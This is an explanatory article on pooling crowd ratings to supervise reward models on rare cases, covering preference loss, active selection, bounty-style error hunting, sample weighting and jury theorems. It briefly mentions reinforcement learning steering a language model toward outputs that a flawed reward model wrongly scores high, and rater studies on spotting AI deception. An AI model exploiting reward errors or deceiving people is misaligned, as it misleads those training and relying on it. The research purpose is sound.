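# Using aggregated crowd ratings to supervise reward models on rare cases

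## Reward models, rare cases and what a crowd rating is

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to guide the system's further training, because people could never grade every output. Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into a usable assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

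A reward model tends to be least reliable where it has the least training data. One possible remedy is to collect judgments of these rare cases from many raters, usually people without special expertise, and combine them into a crowd rating. How well this works depends on whether raters see the rare cases, whether they judge them well, and whether the reward model generalizes to cases that no rater has judged.

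### From comparisons to scores

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. First, raters rank a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Most commonly, a rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. Second, if several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings. Third, they train a reward model on the result. Fourth, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce outputs that score higher.

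The usual way to turn such choices into scores goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 gave each item a positive strength *p*. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on RLHF, derives the training rule from this. Write each strength as e^r, where the score *r* can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A). What remains is

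P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs one number for each answer.

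Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. If two answers to a request for a poison recipe each give part of it away, comparing them provides information about which gives away less, but none about refusing. The formula also cannot represent a crowd whose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation.

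### Human ratings beside AI judges and automatic checks

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback from automatic verification and from rubrics. Automatic verification suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer against a known solution. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges an answer against these criteria and combines the results into a score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks without an automatic check.

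The preferences themselves often come from AI models too. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert describes AI feedback as the default. Price is an obvious reason, since he estimates that a human preference on one prompt costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI preference costs less than a cent. Developers still use human raters, though. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Lambert, the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although the exact mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements are critical at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to auditing the finished system.

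For rare cases, the question is whether people add anything that a cheap AI judge lacks. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data have little noise and more bias. If that held for rare cases, it would be a good argument for using a crowd, since averaging many votes reduces noise but not bias. Lambert presents the rule as informal, though. He also cites research in which the best mixture sent most comparisons to an AI judge and the hard ones to people.

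*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-relevant items, from tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet, the AI model in the main comparison, was right on 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and the raters were wrong on 15.5%. Errors also correlated less between human groups and AI models (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), so a group of people was a better source of correction than a second AI model. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which AI models do badly, but they did not choose items for rarity. Their result therefore shows that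 non-expert votes can contain information that an AI judge lacks, but not how much of that information concerns rare cases.

### Three senses of "rare"

An *infrequent input* is a prompt or answer of a kind that is rare in the data, such as a question in a language with few speakers or about an uncommon disease. The correct judgement may be ordinary, but the reward model was trained on little text of this kind, and a rater may lack the knowledge to judge it.

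An *infrequent class* is a category with few members, whether or not they look unusual. For example, most medical answers from a language model give a safe dose, and an answer with a dangerous dose can differ from them by only one digit. The text is ordinary for both the reward model and the rater, but the exception is hard to notice among so many similar cases.

A *novel situation* is unlike anything in the data. For example, an AI agent with access to a new kind of tool may take actions that nobody foresaw when writing the raters' instructions, and nobody can estimate from past data how often such actions will occur. Ratings can help only if somebody has already encountered or imagined the situation and the reward model generalises from the ratings to similar situations.

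A case can be rare in more than one of these senses, but each sense needs a different remedy. If an input is infrequent, more ratings may be enough, provided the raters understand it. If a class is infrequent, most ratings in a random sample go to cases outside that class, and if a situation is novel, there are no cases to sample.

### How an average hides rare failures

Suppose 1 in 1,000 comparisons involves a rare case, and a reward model gets all of these wrong and all the others right. Its accuracy is 99.9%. A developer who tests it on 1,000 randomly drawn comparisons has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of getting no rare cases, and would then measure its accuracy as 100%.

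In training, too, the rare comparisons supply only 0.1% of the average loss if every comparison has the same loss. But the losses change as the model learns. Once it scores the chosen answer three points higher in common cases, each of those has a loss of about 0.05, while a rare case that it ranks the wrong way by two points has a loss of 2.13. The rare cases then supply about 4% of the average. Training therefore gives more weight to errors, but most of the loss still comes from comparisons that the model already gets right. Developers also usually make a single pass over the preference data to avoid overfitting, so they use each rare comparison to update the model only once.

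The arithmetic shows that overall accuracy would look much the same whether or not a reward model fails on rare cases. None of this proves that reward models do fail on them, since a model may have learned enough about medicine in general from common questions to rank a dangerous dose correctly.

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) argues that the failures are systematic. Research on language models had found scattered groups of neurons that became active specifically for rare words. Liu supposes that reward models likewise develop "circuits", groups of neurons that work together, for rare kinds of comparison. These circuits receive little training signal, so their scores become overconfident and inconsistent. Reinforcement learning then steers the language model towards outputs with wrongly high scores, so even infrequent errors would be harmful.

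Liu also bounds the error in rare cases by the error in common cases plus two terms. The first term grows with the square root of the number of specialised circuits and shrinks with the square root of the number of rare training examples. The second grows with the difference in behaviour between the circuits for rare and common cases. On this account, halving the first term takes four times as many rare examples, which is some support for collecting more ratings. The bound places no limit on the error in a novel situation, because the first term is infinite when there are no examples.

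*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* is a theoretical position paper, with no experiment on a reward model and no proof of the bound. The existence of the circuits in reward models is a hypothesis. The proposed remedy includes generating new inputs that activate the weak circuits and training on a target score for each. Liu does not specify who or what supplies that score, though a crowd could. The more modest claim, that rare cases contribute little signal, follows from the arithmetic above and does not depend on circuits.

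### Misses, false alarms and pooled labels

Prevalence is the share of cases in a stream that belong to the target class, which is 0.1% in the example above. A miss is a real instance that a rater marks as absent, and a false alarm is a non-instance that a rater marks as present. Misses and false alarms need separate counts at low prevalence, because a rater who always answers "absent" in this example is right 99.9% of the time but misses every real instance.

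If ten of 10,000 answers contain a dangerous dose, a careful rater who finds eight of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce eight correct flags and about 100 false alarms. A developer who trusted every flag would then be training mostly on mistakes. Real raters may miss more of the dangerous answers, because people tend to overlook a larger share of instances when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

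Raters don't mark anything "present" or "absent" in pairwise comparisons, but they make the same errors. For example, a rater who prefers the more fluent of two medical answers without noticing that it gives a dangerous dose has made a miss, which looks like any other preference in the training data.

A gold item is a case with a known answer, which the organisers mix in with the other cases to train or test raters. A pooled label combines several raters' judgements of one case into a single label or proportion. If two of three raters call an answer harmful, the pooled label can be "harmful" or 0.67. Pooling multiplies the cost. At Lambert's lowest price of $1 per judgement, five judgements on each of 1,000 random comparisons cost $5,000 and yield, on average, one rare case.

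### What a rater's judgement is for

Calling something a miss assumes that a right answer exists, and using a gold item also assumes that somebody knows it. Coyne asks what would make a rater's answer right, and separates three roles that developers tend to treat as one.

In the *extension* role, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The correct answer is the one the designers would have given, and they can overrule any rater. In the *evidence* role, raters supply information the designers lack, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people find a joke offensive. In the *authority* role, a representative group of raters has the right to decide how the system should behave. Its decision counts because of who the raters are, and there is no independent correct answer to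 check it against.

Coyne draws practical consequences for each role:

| Role | What "correct" means | Suitable raters | Checks on raters | Pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the designers would have answered | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgements | Designers' gold items; agreement among raters | Usually the winning side |
| Evidence about a fact | What is true, whatever anyone believes | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | Usually the winning side |
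| Evidence about a community's views | What the community thinks, including its divisions | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither gold items nor agreement | The proportion of votes |
| Authority | Whatever the group legitimately decides | A random, representative sample | Neither gold items nor agreement | A question of fairness; majority rule is the usual starting point |

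Suppose ten raters split seven to three on whether an answer is harmful. If the designers want the raters to apply the designers' policy, the three dissenters are noise. If the question is one of fact, the three are probably wrong, though they may be the only ones who noticed the problem. If the ratings are a survey of community standards, the result is 0.7, and rounding it up to "harmful" loses information. If the raters have the authority to decide, the majority's answer stands, provided that majority rule was a fair procedure.

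Coyne recommends choosing the role of crowd ratings according to the question. Ratings should serve as evidence about facts when the question is medication dosage, and as evidence about a community when it is offensiveness. They should carry authority on whether an assistant takes a stance on a political controversy, while its designers should largely decide its tone of voice. Mixing these roles can defeat the purpose of the ratings. For example, developers who remove raters for disagreeing with them cannot then present the remaining votes as the verdict of an independent public.

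In Coyne's own examples, the designers seem to have influenced the crowd most on unusual cases, where independent votes would have been most informative. The researchers behind InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", but they also kept a channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne criticises that channel for diluting the raters' independent judgement, but allows that it may have been necessary in practice.

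### Whether pooling improves alignment

In its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, raises the open question of whether pooling several raters' responses, weighted by their confidence, can improve the alignment of a model trained on them. The weights could apply to single responses, so that a rater's hesitant answers count for less, or to raters, so that those whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy count for less.

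Taking raters' confidence into account can change which answer wins. For example, if two raters prefer answer A and are each 55% sure, while a third prefers B and is 90% sure, a majority vote selects A. Averaging the three probabilities that A is better (0.55, 0.55 and 0.10) gives 0.40, which selects B. This improves the result if the third rater saw a dangerous dose that the others overlooked, but makes it worse if that rater is merely overconfident.

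AISI makes two assumptions about the problem. The first is that the quality of an output has a true value that somebody could know in principle, even if it is not immediately apparent. The second is that the model has more expertise on the task than the people rating it. The first assumption places the question in Coyne's evidence role, which covers dangerous doses but mostly excludes tone of voice and political controversy. The second makes the problem hard, because raters who all know less than the model may all be wrong in the same way, and neither more votes nor honest confidence ratings would reveal the error.

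Shi and colleagues address a closely related question but do not settle this one. They recorded each rater's confidence on a five-point scale but chose the group answer by unweighted plurality vote. They used confidence to choose between the human answer and the AI model's. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule in each scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. They also measured only the quality of the judgements, whereas AISI asks about the model trained on them.

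## Finding the rare cases to show to raters

Raters can only judge the cases they are shown. If one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose, a developer has to draw about a million answers at random to find 100 like it. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built a content filter, reports that 0.04% of a sample of user prompts contained self-harm content and 0.017% contained hateful content with threats. At those rates, collecting 100 examples at random would take about 250,000 prompts for self-harm and 590,000 for threats.

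*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports an experiment on hate speech in TikTok comments in which a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. At these prices, labelling a million answers once costs $83,000 with human raters and roughly $1,000 with an AI model. The model could therefore screen all the answers, and raters could label only the ones it flags. Suppose 100 of the million answers are dangerous, and the model catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Raters then see about 10,100 answers, and one label for each costs about $840. But they never see the ten dangerous answers the model missed, which may be the ones that most needed human judgement.

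Markov and colleagues measured how much such screening helps. In each of three rounds, their filter scored 500,000 texts from real use, and they chose about 2,000 for labelling. They drew some at random, some from texts that the filter scored above a threshold, and some from texts with scores near 0.5, where the filter was least certain. About 40% of the chosen texts were undesired, compared with 3.4% in a purely random selection. The share of threatening hate rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from about two examples to about 40 in 6,000 labels.

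For some subcategories, several rounds of this still produced very few examples, so the team had a language model write new ones in the style of the existing ones and sent them for labelling. Novel situations always require something similar.

A reward model has only scores, without the named categories one can search for with a content filter, so most methods for choosing comparisons start from signs that the scores are unreliable.

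### Cases on which reward models disagree

An ensemble is a set of models that developers train for the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the data. A developer can run an ensemble of reward models on a large pool of unlabelled comparisons and send raters the ones on which the models disagree most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) gives a common measure of disagreement, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of models that prefer answer A. With five models, a unanimous choice scores 0, a four-to-one split 0.16 and a three-to-two split 0.24.

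Disagreement differs from low confidence. If every model gives A a 50% chance, people may simply be divided, and another label would teach the models little. If half the models give A a 10% chance and the other half 90%, at least some of them are wrong, and a label would help to show which. A criterion known as information gain captures the difference:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

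H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a prediction of 50% and 0 for a prediction of 0% or 100%. The gain is zero if all the models predict 50%, and 0.53 bits if half predict 10% and half predict 90%.

In practice, the results for language models have been weak. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and obtained the human label for the most informative one, judged by either ensemble disagreement or low confidence, until they had 4,096 labels. Neither measure produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. In a further test with artificial labels, for which they knew the correct probabilities, the correlation between disagreement and the models' actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected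 that the models were too similar because they had fine-tuned all of them from the same language model.

Their experiment measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons and did not search for rare cases. Picking one comparison in 16 can raise the share of rare cases at most sixteenfold. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, all the candidates together would have contained only six or seven rare cases.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison with current methods. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, an ensemble estimated each answer's score and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule picked two answers for an AI judge to compare. A reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs scored 0.568 on RewardBench 2, a standard test. Choosing the most uncertain pairs gave 0.587, a difference within the 0.02 that the paper treats as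 noise. Two rules designed to find the best answers did worse than random choice, at 0.514 and 0.520. The rules that did better, at 0.602 and 0.629, looked for pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues explain that such pairs give a clearer training signal than two answers of similar quality.

A rule that favours large predicted differences would tend to miss rare cases like the dangerous dose, because two answers that differ by one digit will usually have a small predicted difference. These rules also choose only between answers to a given prompt. Every prompt in the pool gets a label, so raters give a rare prompt no more attention than any other.

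### When the labels come from a crowd

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested active selection on both real crowd labels and artificial ones. Their tasks were simulated robot control and maze navigation, and their reward models were tiny compared with language models. They compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including an ensemble and their own new method. Each method could request 60 labels from a pool of 150,000 comparisons.

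When a single simulated rater supplied the labels, choosing comparisons by information gain significantly beat random choice for three of the five methods, and the ensemble improved the most. When a human crowd supplied the labels, choosing by information gain didn't beat random choice for any of the five, and none predicted the crowd's preferences well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the raters wanted different things. All five methods learn a single set of preferences, but a crowd may hold several that conflict.

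They did not test this explanation separately, but one detail supports it. Active selection kept its advantage even with random errors in 5% to 15% of the artificial labels. Real raters may make more errors than that, however, and 60 labels are few for learning from a crowd. If the explanation is right, the problem should be smaller for questions of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, than for questions of taste.

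A developer could also try to choose the rater along with the question. This would matter most for rare inputs, which only some raters can judge. The system in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) chooses the questions but not the raters. After each attempt at a task, it computes its uncertainty about whether each action was the best available. It shows the most uncertain actions to a crowd, whose members answer "right" or "wrong". It then estimates each member's reliability from the accumulated answers and gives more weight to reliable members.

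In preliminary tests on simple games and simulated blood glucose control, this sped up learning in most tasks. The feedback acts directly on the agent's choice of actions, so it produces a better-trained agent rather than a reward model. The crowd was also simulated, and each member had a single level of reliability for all questions. A human rater who is right about common questions may know nothing about a rare disease, which a single reliability score would hide.

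### Why confident errors stay hidden

Suppose a reward model scores a fluent answer that recommends a dangerous dose four points above a safe answer. By the formula for comparisons, the model predicts a 98% chance that the dangerous answer is better. A method that looks for predictions near 50% will put this comparison at the bottom of the list, among thousands of easy ones for which 98% is justified, and no method can separate them using the prediction alone.

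An ensemble helps only if at least one of its models gets the comparison right. If the training data contained no dangerous doses, all the models may have learned to prefer fluent answers, in which case their disagreement will be zero. Nobody then labels the comparison, so the error goes uncorrected and the next round of selection leaves the comparison out again. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine*, call such confident errors "unknown unknowns" and low-confidence errors "known unknowns". Uncertainty sampling, the general name for choosing the least certain cases, finds only known unknowns.

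These neglected labels would often be the most useful. Under the usual training rule, an error of four points has a loss of 4.02, almost six times the loss when the model is undecided. Zhou and Biyik's own method is an exception because the size of its updates depends on σ(1 − σ), where σ is the predicted probability. This factor falls from 0.25 when the model is undecided to 0.018 when σ is 98%. With their method, a confident error would therefore change the model little, even after a rater had pointed it out.

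### Looking for mistakes in the labels

Another approach is to predict which comparisons an AI judge has mislabelled and have people relabel those. In *RLTHF* (2025), a general-purpose language model first labels all the comparisons according to written instructions. The developers then train a reward model on these labels and use its scores on the same data to find groups of comparisons that are probably mislabelled. People relabel these, and the process repeats with the corrected data. *RLTHF* reports that this method can match the quality of full human annotation with much less human work.

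This can catch an AI judge's confident mistakes when they conflict with its other labels. But if the judge prefers the fluent answer in every comparison about medication, its labels are consistent and the reward model fits them easily, so the mistakes don't stand out. Rare cases are especially prone to this problem because few other comparisons are similar enough to contradict a wrong label.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the reward model's errors to find more comparisons to label. They test the current model on comparisons that people have carefully checked. For each one the model gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar comparisons from a large unchecked pool. For each one it gets right, they retrieve fewer as its confidence rises, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. Language models then label the retrieved comparisons, using similar human-checked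 examples as a guide. A crowd could do this labelling instead.

The method finds errors even where the model is confident, because it compares every prediction with a human answer. But it needs at least one checked example of each kind of error. In the second stage, which covered tens of millions of comparisons and involved no people, Liu and colleagues didn't request a new label when the reward model already agreed with the recorded preference, so a mistake shared by the original label and the reward model could go uncorrected.

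Their tests also suggest that finding a case is of limited use if raters then have too little information to judge it. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When raters also had guidance on each comparison and could use search engines and other tools, the gain was 3.2 points.

### Paying people to find confident errors

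In experiments from 2011, Attenberg and colleagues asked people to search for errors made by two classifiers, which protected advertisers by detecting web pages with hate speech or adult content. To show why such errors are hard to find, they describe a classifier that is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of pages are hateful, a reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. Those pages would also include about 1,000 harmless ones wrongly flagged as hateful.

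In the first version of the task, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each confirmed error. Trusted reviewers took between a few minutes and a few hours to decide whether the classifier was wrong, so workers could not tell how well they were doing. Attenberg and colleagues therefore had the classifier respond immediately, and paid the bonus after a reviewer confirmed the error.

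Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, since these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The next version split the work into separate tasks for misses and false alarms, so the system could immediately reject submissions of the wrong kind. Finally, workers earned larger bonuses for mistakes the classifier made with more confidence.

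The comparison method randomly sampled equal numbers of pages from each level of classifier confidence, which already finds more errors than ordinary random sampling.

| Classifier | Errors among pages in the random sample | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. The percentages understate the effort involved, since finding a page takes longer than judging one, but the potential saving is large. At 8.3 cents a label, inspecting 20,000 random pages to find one missed page would cost $1,660. A worker who found one earned a bonus of at most 50 cents, and there was the added cost of reviewing about four submissions per error. Pay would have to be higher today, but it could rise a lot before this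 method cost as much as random inspection.

The errors workers found also had patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on some of these errors, and it did well on the rest. It did poorly on errors from the random sample, so the two methods had found different kinds of error. The researchers left open how best to use the errors workers found in training, and warned that giving too much weight to extreme mistakes can damage a model.

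Workers could write a prompt and two answers, and be paid more the further the reward model scored the worse answer above the better one. Other raters would have to confirm which answer was worse, which takes medical knowledge when one answer gives a dangerous dose. The method also depends on what workers think to try. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives them a starting point by deriving simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions and challenging workers with one rule at a time. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people for finding images that leading classifiers got wrong.

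### Recovering the true frequencies

All these methods make rare cases more common in the queue than in reality. This can change how raters judge these cases, and it distorts any estimate of how often they occur. Someone who mistook Markov and colleagues' queue for a random sample would conclude that 40% of the traffic was undesired, about twelve times the real share.

The remedy is to record each case's probability of selection and weight the case by 1 divided by that probability. A case with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 cases when it is selected, so on average it counts once.

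In the earlier example, 100 of the million answers contain dangerous doses. The screener flags 10,089 answers, including 90 of the dangerous ones, and raters see all of them. The developer also shows raters a random 1% of the rest, about 9,900 answers. Dangerous answers make up about 0.45% of the queue, 45 times their real share. Each flagged answer has a weight of 1, and each randomly sampled answer has a weight of 100. If the random sample contains none of the ten dangerous answers that the screener missed, the weighted estimate of the number of dangerous answers is 90. If it contains one, the estimate is 190. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 100, the true number, but a single estimate can be far off. Estimates from a larger random sample would vary less.

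A case can also enter the queue by more than one route. If it has a 0.2% chance of being selected at random and an independent 5% chance of being selected for its high score, its total probability of selection is 1 − (0.998 × 0.95), or 5.19%. Its weight is therefore about 19.

Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection. If a developer always takes the 2,000 most uncertain comparisons, confident errors are never selected, so no weight can account for them. Markov and colleagues avoided this by always choosing some texts at random. Pages that workers submit in a contest have no known probability of selection, so they can show that a kind of error exists but not how common it is.

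Weights also magnify raters' mistakes. If raters wrongly mark 1% of the safe answers in the random sample as dangerous, they produce 99 false alarms, each with a weight of 100. These and the false alarms among the flagged answers raise the estimate from about 100 dangerous answers to about 10,000.

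## What pooling many votes gains

Asking several people to judge each answer would remove most of those false alarms. Suppose three raters judge every answer, each with the same 1% error rate and making mistakes independently. If at least two must flag an answer, false alarms fall from about 10,000 per million answers to about 300. Pooling can also reduce misses, but under this rule only if each rater notices dangerous doses more than half the time.

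### A majority of independent raters

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote and its members are competent and independent. In the simplest case, every rater has the same probability *p* of being right.

A majority of three is right if all three raters are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 these add up to 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. For any odd number of raters *n*,

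P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of *n*.

| Each rater right | 3 raters | 9 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

To see why the direction changes at 50%, add two raters to a group of n = 2m + 1. The new votes matter only if the old vote was as close as possible. They correct a wrong majority if *m* of the old raters were right and both new ones are, and they overturn a right majority if m + 1 were right and both new ones are wrong. The difference between the two probabilities is

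gain = C(n, m) × (p(1 − p))^(m + 1) × (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, which happens whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.6, going from one rater to three gains 0.24 × 0.2, or 4.8 percentage points.

The relevant *p* is a rater's accuracy on the kind of case in question, which can be far from their overall accuracy. Suppose 0.1% of answers contain a dangerous dose, and each rater notices 40% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. A single rater is right about 95% of the time. A majority vote of nine raters is right 99.9% of the time but finds only 27% of the dangerous doses, so pooling increases misses even though it improves overall accuracy. Pooling also increased misses in an experiment with images of blood cells.

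These raters still supply useful information, because they flag dangerous answers eight times as often as safe ones. If three flags out of nine are enough, the group catches 77% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 0.8% of the safe ones, better than a single rater on both measures. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) state in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* that the required share of votes should lie between the raters' false-positive rate and their true-positive rate, here 5% and 40%. A simple majority falls outside that range. Even with the better threshold, only about 8% of the flagged answers would be dangerous, so someone would have to check them again.

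### Raters who make the same mistakes

Real raters aren't independent. They read the same text and often share the same gaps in knowledge, so their errors tend to coincide.

Suppose each rater gives an answer a numerical score, and the error in each score has variance *v*. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is nv + n(n − 1)ρv, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That equals the variance of an average of *m* independent scores when

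m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This *m* is the effective number of raters. At ρ = 0.1, 100 ratings are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about nine, independent ratings. Adding more ratings cannot raise *m* above 1/ρ, which is ten in this case.

| Correlation | 5 ratings | 20 ratings | 100 ratings | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

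Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, proved that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Large crowds are therefore poor value. At $1 a rating and a correlation of 0.1, going from 20 ratings to 100 costs an extra $80 per case and adds the equivalent of about two independent ratings. That money would usually be better spent on more cases, or on raters with a different background whose errors correlate less with those of the first group.

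The formula describes random scatter around the raters' average view, and says nothing about a bias common to all of them.

Raters' errors can be correlated simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and 20% of the time on hard ones, for an average of 60%. A majority of nine is then right on 72% of cases, almost the same as the 73% for independent raters with the same average. A majority of 101 is right on 80%, compared with 98% for independent raters, and no larger crowd can do better than 80%. A developer who tried only small groups could easily miss this difference.

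The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann reach a similar conclusion about Condorcet's theorem in *Jury Theorems*. They argue that its assumptions of independence and competence are in tension with each other. They accept that larger groups are more reliable, but think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified assumptions.

### Crowds against experts

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is an early comparison of expert and non-expert judgements on language tasks. It used ten non-expert judgements of each item, collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task, raters scored 100 news headlines for six emotions. A single expert's scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with those of the other experts. The averaged scores of four non-experts reached 0.59, and those of ten reached 0.67. The number of non-experts needed to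 match an expert varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten fell slightly short on fear.

In another task, raters decided whether one sentence followed from another. The majority vote of ten raters was right on 89.7% of items, a little below the 91% to 96% agreement among experts. When raters had to pick the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, the majority differed from the experts' answer key on only one passage, where the key turned out to be wrong. All these tasks need little beyond ordinary reading ability, and Snow and colleagues do not report results for rare categories separately.

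Evidence about misses and false alarms comes mainly from medicine. Wolf and colleagues used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, who decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. The researchers repeatedly drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and pooled their decisions. On average, a single radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer and 34% of those without. With a suitable voting threshold, groups of five recalled 86% of the women with cancer at about the same false-alarm rate. With a higher threshold, groups of five cut false alarms to 23% while finding about as many cancers as a single radiologist. Gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

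If the radiologists' errors had been independent and every mammogram equally difficult, a majority vote of five would have found 91% of the cancers with a false-alarm rate of 21%. The real groups did much worse, as expected with correlated errors. The raters were specialists, so the experiment shows the value of a second opinion but doesn't show that non-experts can replace specialists.

Pooling can also do worse than relying on the best member of a group. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* summarises research led by Ralf Kurvers (2016), which used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Pooled diagnoses beat the best doctor in a group only when the doctors were about equally accurate. For example, if three independent raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. If the weaker two are right 85% of the time, the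 majority is right 95% of the time. *Diagnoses* covers overall diagnostic accuracy and doesn't give separate results for rare diseases.

This is a particular concern for rare inputs, which perhaps only one rater in a group understands. But a developer can rely on that rater only if they know who it is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in readings of spine images. It recommends pooling when nobody knows in advance how accurate the raters are, because the group is still more accurate than its average member. When the raters' accuracy is known, a developer can give the better ones more weight.

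The most direct test of non-experts on a hard task used photographs of skin lesions. Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, collected 144,383 opinions in two weeks through an app that turns labelling into a game. The crowd's most common answer was right for 78.1% of images. Dermatologists with at least ten years' experience had averaged 74.7% on images from the same collection. Both figures are averages over all images, about 60% of which showed ordinary moles, so they don't measure the crowd's accuracy on rare diseases.

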